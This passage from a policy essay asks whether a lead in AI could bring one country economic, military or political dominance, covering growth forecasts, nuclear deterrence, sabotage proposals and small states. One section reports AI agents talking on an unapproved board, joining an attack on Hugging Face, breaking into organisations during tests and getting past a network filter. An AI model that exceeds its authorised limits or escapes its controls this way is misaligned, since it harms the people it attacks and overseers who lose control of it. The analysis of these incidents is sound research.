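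Sytsma's equations make other simplifications that probably exaggerate the extremes. They include only two blocs, and nobody forms new alliances against the leader. They also keep the strength of copying constant, however wide the gap between the blocs. If a wider gap made copying more rewarding, the follower would put more effort into copying, and the gap could level off at some large size instead of growing for ever. Sytsma says he is describing possible mechanisms, not predicting what will happen.

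### What economists forecast

Most economists expect nothing like this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It reports that the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with the usual forecasts of 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run. The respondents therefore expected AI to raise growth but not to transform it.

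The survey also asked the economists to imagine rapid progress, with AI better than people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, they expected growth of 3.3 per cent in 2030 and 3.5 per cent in 2050 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 per cent to 55, and the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 per cent of the country's wealth, up from about 71.

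An economy would be about a quarter larger by 2050 if it grew by 3.5 per cent a year instead of 2.5 per cent. That is a large gain but a poor basis for global dominance. If the United States grew at the faster rate and every other country grew at 2.5 per cent, its share of world output would take about 113 years to rise from a quarter to half. If it grew by 30 per cent a year, the same rise would take less than five years.

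InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* notes that some academic models of fully autonomous AI project growth of 30 per cent or more. The researchers it cites suggest that the survey's forecasts may be so much lower because respondents relied too heavily on the historical figures the survey showed them, or because the scenario was milder than what the industry's boldest forecasters have in mind.

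The employment forecast gives some support to the second explanation. If 55 per cent of adults are still in the labour force in 2050, people must still be doing a great deal of work that AI can't do or that nobody wants it to do. Davidson and Sytsma assume that no such work remains. The economists' forecasts are therefore weak evidence about what would follow if AI replaced all labour, but they suggest that most economists don't expect this to happen by 2050, even if AI is better than people at most tasks by 2030.

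## Whether a lead would become military and political power

A country could dominate others without outgrowing them economically if its AI gave it weapons they could not defend against. But the owner of a better model would still have to keep control of it, overcome rivals' nuclear weapons before those rivals caught up or interfered, and be willing to use the advantage.

### Whether the leader controls its own AI

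Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine assumes whoever builds superintelligence can direct it. In the incidents of 2026, the leading companies lost control of much weaker systems, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

OpenAI meant the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July to work separately. METR, which tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company learned on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

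An army could not rely on such a system the way it relies on a missile. If the AI attacked a target nobody had chosen, it could draw its owner into an unwanted war. Armies might enforce the boundaries that Woodward and Rogoyski think OpenAI failed to enforce. But a military system would have to stay within its limits while breaking into other people's networks, and OpenAI's agents escaped their limits during a hacking test.

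Losing control of models also delays their developers. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios, and kept its largest planned run on hold until late in the month. In September an agent got past a network filter during training, and the company said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

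These delays were short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But American companies lead their Chinese competitors by only a few months, so several such pauses could use up much of the lead. A government that refused to pause would be relying on a system in war that it had reason to distrust.

### Finding every weapon at once

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against racing to build superintelligence. It says that a decisive military advantage would require a very fast jump in military ability, since rivals could probably keep up with a gradual improvement, and that the jump must also stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening retaliation.

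In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained that nuclear deterrence depends on a "second strike", the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. An attacker could try to prevent a second strike by destroying all of its rival's weapons first, disabling the command system that fires them, or shooting down the missiles in flight. Nuclear powers hide and duplicate their weapons to make this difficult.

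Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely works through seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of their surface wakes. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

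The attacker also has to find every submarine. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. A single survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. To be 99 per cent sure of success, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each submarine. In practice the chances would be linked, because a sensor that found one submarine would probably find others. But then the attacker would be risking its cities on one method it could never fully test.

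Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks. These missiles look more vulnerable, since AI is already good at searching huge numbers of images. In most published studies, the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be, so narrowing down that area reduces the number of warheads needed. But the defender can hang nets over roads, build dummy trucks and drive faster, none of which requires good AI.

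### Command systems and missile defence

Lalwani says the American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy thinks AI-assisted hacking is the most plausible way to disrupt such a system, but also the hardest to assess. Testing an attack on the real network would risk discovery and might look like the start of a war.

Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered them to fire if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its readings indicated that the leadership was gone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automatic launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz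 and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. AI might therefore strengthen the deterrent of a country that was behind in AI, though it would also increase the risk of accidental war.

A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to track and hit objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. If a defence stopped 95 per cent of 300 warheads, 15 would get through. Decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors, and a country could also deliver a bomb by underwater drone or smuggle it in.

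AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* is less reassuring and argues that AI-assisted research could change the nuclear balance by the mid-2030s. Pimpale explains in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the surveillance satellites, space-based interceptors and precise missiles needed to strike an enemy's nuclear forces all use known technology. They are too expensive or slow to build at the required scale today, but AI could change that. More precise missiles would also kill fewer civilians, which might make a first strike easier to order. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an attacker might be able to hit mobile nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

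This argument is worth taking seriously because it relies on known physics. But rivals would see thousands of satellites going up and have time to respond. Winter-Levy thinks rivals could more easily miss a breakthrough in how a country analyses the images and signals it already collects.

The speed of change matters most. A paper from OpenAI imagines AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. In that scenario, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines went on its first patrol, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's working life. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also warns that strategic defences take very long to modify. It says constant innovation could probably preserve some means of retaliation, at the risk of an arms race.

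Specialists also disagree about whether a first strike that destroyed only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal would be worth anything. Winter-Levy says most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. But American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, better AI could make American threats more believable without making a first strike safe.

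Lawfare argues that the winner of the race to AGI will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and that everyone will be in danger if it doesn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country that merely believes a rival could find its weapons might become readier to fire them at the first ambiguous warning. So a lead in AI could make the leader less safe even if it never made a first strike feasible. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally have much less protection, and a leader might coerce them long before it could coerce Russia or China.

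### Whether the armed forces could use it

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, helped run the Pentagon's work on new weapons under President Biden. In his adoption-capacity theory, he argues that countries need money to acquire a military innovation and an organisation that can change enough to use it. Expensive innovations that fit existing habits favour rich armed forces. Those that require major reorganisation can favour newcomers, because a force that is already winning sees little reason to change.

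Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was the world's best at battleship warfare and at first wanted the aircraft mainly to spot targets for battleships. Japan and the United States used carriers as floating airfields and transformed naval warfare. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) warns that the United States could repeat Britain's mistake with AI. He compares AI to electricity rather than a weapon, and expects civilian AI to spread quickly to many armies. Military AI that came mainly from secret defence research would be harder to copy and would give the first country to develop it a larger advantage.

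In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz says the Pentagon changes slowly. Moving about 0.05 per cent of the defence budget to a program for thousands of cheap autonomous weapons took more than 40 briefings to Congress. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while China puts them to military use faster.

Horowitz thinks war has entered an era of "precise mass", in which almost anyone can afford large numbers of accurate weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he cites Ukraine, the Red Sea and the conflict between Israel and Iran as evidence. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* told ChinaTalk that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets 15 to 20 per cent of the time, but that the rate rises to more than 80 per cent after about 30 minutes of training when AI guides the last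 stretch of the flight. An average pilot would then need about 1.25 drones per hit instead of five to seven.

That huge improvement does not take a frontier model. An army with slightly worse software and ten times as many drones would probably win. Horowitz's theory fits today's AI well, but it is less certain to fit AI that could design the weapons, run the factories and plan the reorganisation. He accepts that the equivalent of 10,000 tireless Einsteins would produce many breakthroughs, though he thinks it is hard to predict which would come when.

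### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival that expected to lose everything might not wait for the leader to succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on that fear. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang went on to lead Meta's new laboratory. They worry about a "strategic monopoly", in which AI gives one state weapons so powerful that other states are at its mercy.

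Under a proposal called "mutual assured AI malfunction", modelled on mutual assured destruction, rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to get sole control of superintelligence. They would begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to spoil training runs. If that failed, they would openly attack power supplies or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Ideally, every state would expect this and none would make the attempt. To keep a conflict from getting out of hand, states would make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres away from cities.

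An attempt to gain dominance through AI is harder to recognize than a nuclear attack because it may look like ordinary commercial research. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI that improves itself as the main route to a monopoly. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research, and nobody has said what share of AI-led research should trigger an attack.

Horowitz doubts that China would start a war to stop American AGI. China's leaders would have to believe that AGI is a finish line, that coming second is worthless, and that they know what to attack and when. If they doubted even one of these, they might try to catch up instead, especially since the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

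Quieter sabotage is less risky but also less effective. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was an exceptional technical success, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Horowitz points out that a large AI company has other data centres if it loses one. It can also keep copies of a finished model elsewhere. But if the leader is only a few months ahead, sabotage that delays it by a few months would be enough to erase its lead.

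### A promise not to use the lead

The United States could try to remove the reason for an attack by promising restraint. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define "trampling" as using AI to threaten another country's survival. They are not sure AI will ever make this possible, but they think a government that feared it might think preventing it was worth the risk of nuclear war.

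Such a promise is hard to believe because American intentions could change under a new president, or once the country had so much power. A penalty that looks large today might also seem trivial compared with world domination. Patell and Guest compare four ways to back up the promise with a cost.

| Kind of cost | When the United States would pay | Why a rival might still doubt the promise |
|---|---|---|
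| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Later, if it broke the promise | Voters might not care, and other countries might be too weak to punish it |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it did later | An aggressive government would also pay to avoid an early attack |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it did | An aggressive government would accept these too |
| Reducible costs, such as a deposit | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | The deposit might be worth less than domination |

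Patell and Guest consider a deposit one of the more promising options, but admit that it has little precedent. The United States could also build AI that refused to help with trampling. That would reassure rivals completely if they could be certain of it, but developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to check that there was no other model in a secret data centre.

A rival is easier to reassure if it is uncertain to begin with. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to dominate its rivals. The overall risk of being dominated is 12.5 per cent. If American promises cut the last of the three figures to 20 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 5 per cent, which might be low enough to keep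 the rival from attacking. The rival would also need to rely on the promises only until it caught up.

### Four years of nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for such a lead is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union or to rule the world.

The American nuclear monopoly probably made Stalin more careful. During the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, the United States sent bombers to Britain, and the Soviet Union did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city. The bomb also made Americans more comfortable about bringing most of their army home. But the monopoly won the United States few concessions. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and in China in 1949.

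One reason was that the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, and these might not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. Winter-Levy emphasises the political reasons, which were that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise attack and did not want another war. He also points to later defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where a huge technological advantage did not bring political control. Today the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but little power to make it do what they want.

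The monopoly ended sooner than American intelligence had thought likely, partly because spies had passed on the design of the bomb.

AI could give its owner more power than early atomic bombs did. Unlike a bomb, AI could design better versions of itself and run factories, and its owner can make thousands of copies if it has enough chips. The leading country could also use AI in ways less shocking than a nuclear strike, such as cyberattacks, so its public might object less.

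In other ways, an AI monopoly would be weaker than the nuclear one. AI companies sell their best models to customers who may copy them, which the United States did not do with atomic bombs. The end of the nuclear monopoly was also easy to detect, because an American aircraft picked up radioactive material within days of the first Soviet test. An AI leader might not know whether it was still ahead, which would make acting on its lead much riskier. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* still recommends that people who study AI apply Cold War thinking about deterrence, with discernment.

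### If a small state led

Unlike the United States and China, a Gulf monarchy with the best AI in the world could not protect its lead with its own nuclear weapons and industry.

Sabotage would be much less risky against such a state. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and neither country could respond with nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025, but it is unclear whether Pakistan would risk nuclear war over a data centre. Iranian drones can reach the Gulf's data centres, as the strikes of March 2026 showed. The monarchies also import most of their food and get much of their drinking water from desalination plants, so a blockade could hurt them quickly.

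Washington could pressure the state to give it control of the model without attacking. It could stop selling chips to the state, order American staff to leave or threaten to withdraw its protection. The state could turn to China for help, but China might also ask for control of the model.

A Gulf state would also struggle to turn good designs into weapons. *Engines of power*, a study of how armed forces adopted electricity, gives the example of Russia, which pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but whose electrical industry was too weak to take full advantage of military electrification. A Gulf state whose AI designed a better drone would probably have to buy many of the parts abroad, and its suppliers might work out the design.

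Some people who expect an intelligence explosion think a large enough head start would outweigh all this. If AI made research 100 times faster, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at today's pace. For comparison, a small modern air force could beat a much larger one from the 1970s. The leading state could sell software and medicines, use the money to buy machines and raw materials, and have advanced robot factories running before its rivals built their first.

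That argument assumes that nobody attacks or blockades the state in the meantime, and that rivals with many more chips could not quickly repeat the breakthrough. If the state had 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States had 75 per cent, the Americans could run 15 times as many experiments once they knew what to look for. Six months is also very little time to build an industry, since xAI took four months just to equip its Memphis data centre.

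Secrecy might give the state more time, but a laboratory with thousands of foreign employees is hard to hide. The state also could not sell access to its model without revealing how good it was.

### What a small state could gain instead

Britain's nuclear program suggests a more realistic benefit: better access to an ally's technology. British scientists had helped build the first atomic bomb, but in 1946 the US Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear weapon designs with it. The launch of the first Soviet satellite had also made the US government more eager to cooperate. Britain did not become a superpower again, and it still relies on American missiles, but its own program helped it get access that most allies never got.

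A Gulf state with a frontier model might bargain in the same way, offering to coordinate its safety rules and exports with Washington in return for chips and access to American models. It would also be safe from a sudden cut-off like the one in June 2026, at least until its chips wore out. It could offer the same security to countries that did not want to depend on the United States or China. Those customers would have their own reasons to oppose an attack on its data centres.

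The revenue could be large but might not bring much profit. Annual revenue the size of Anthropic's would equal nearly 8 per cent of Saudi Arabia's economy, but Anthropic still makes a small operating loss.

The state might get most of these benefits without leading. Britain was years behind the United States when it tested its first bomb. Even a model a few months behind the frontier would bring some bargaining power, and Washington and other governments would have less reason to stop the project.
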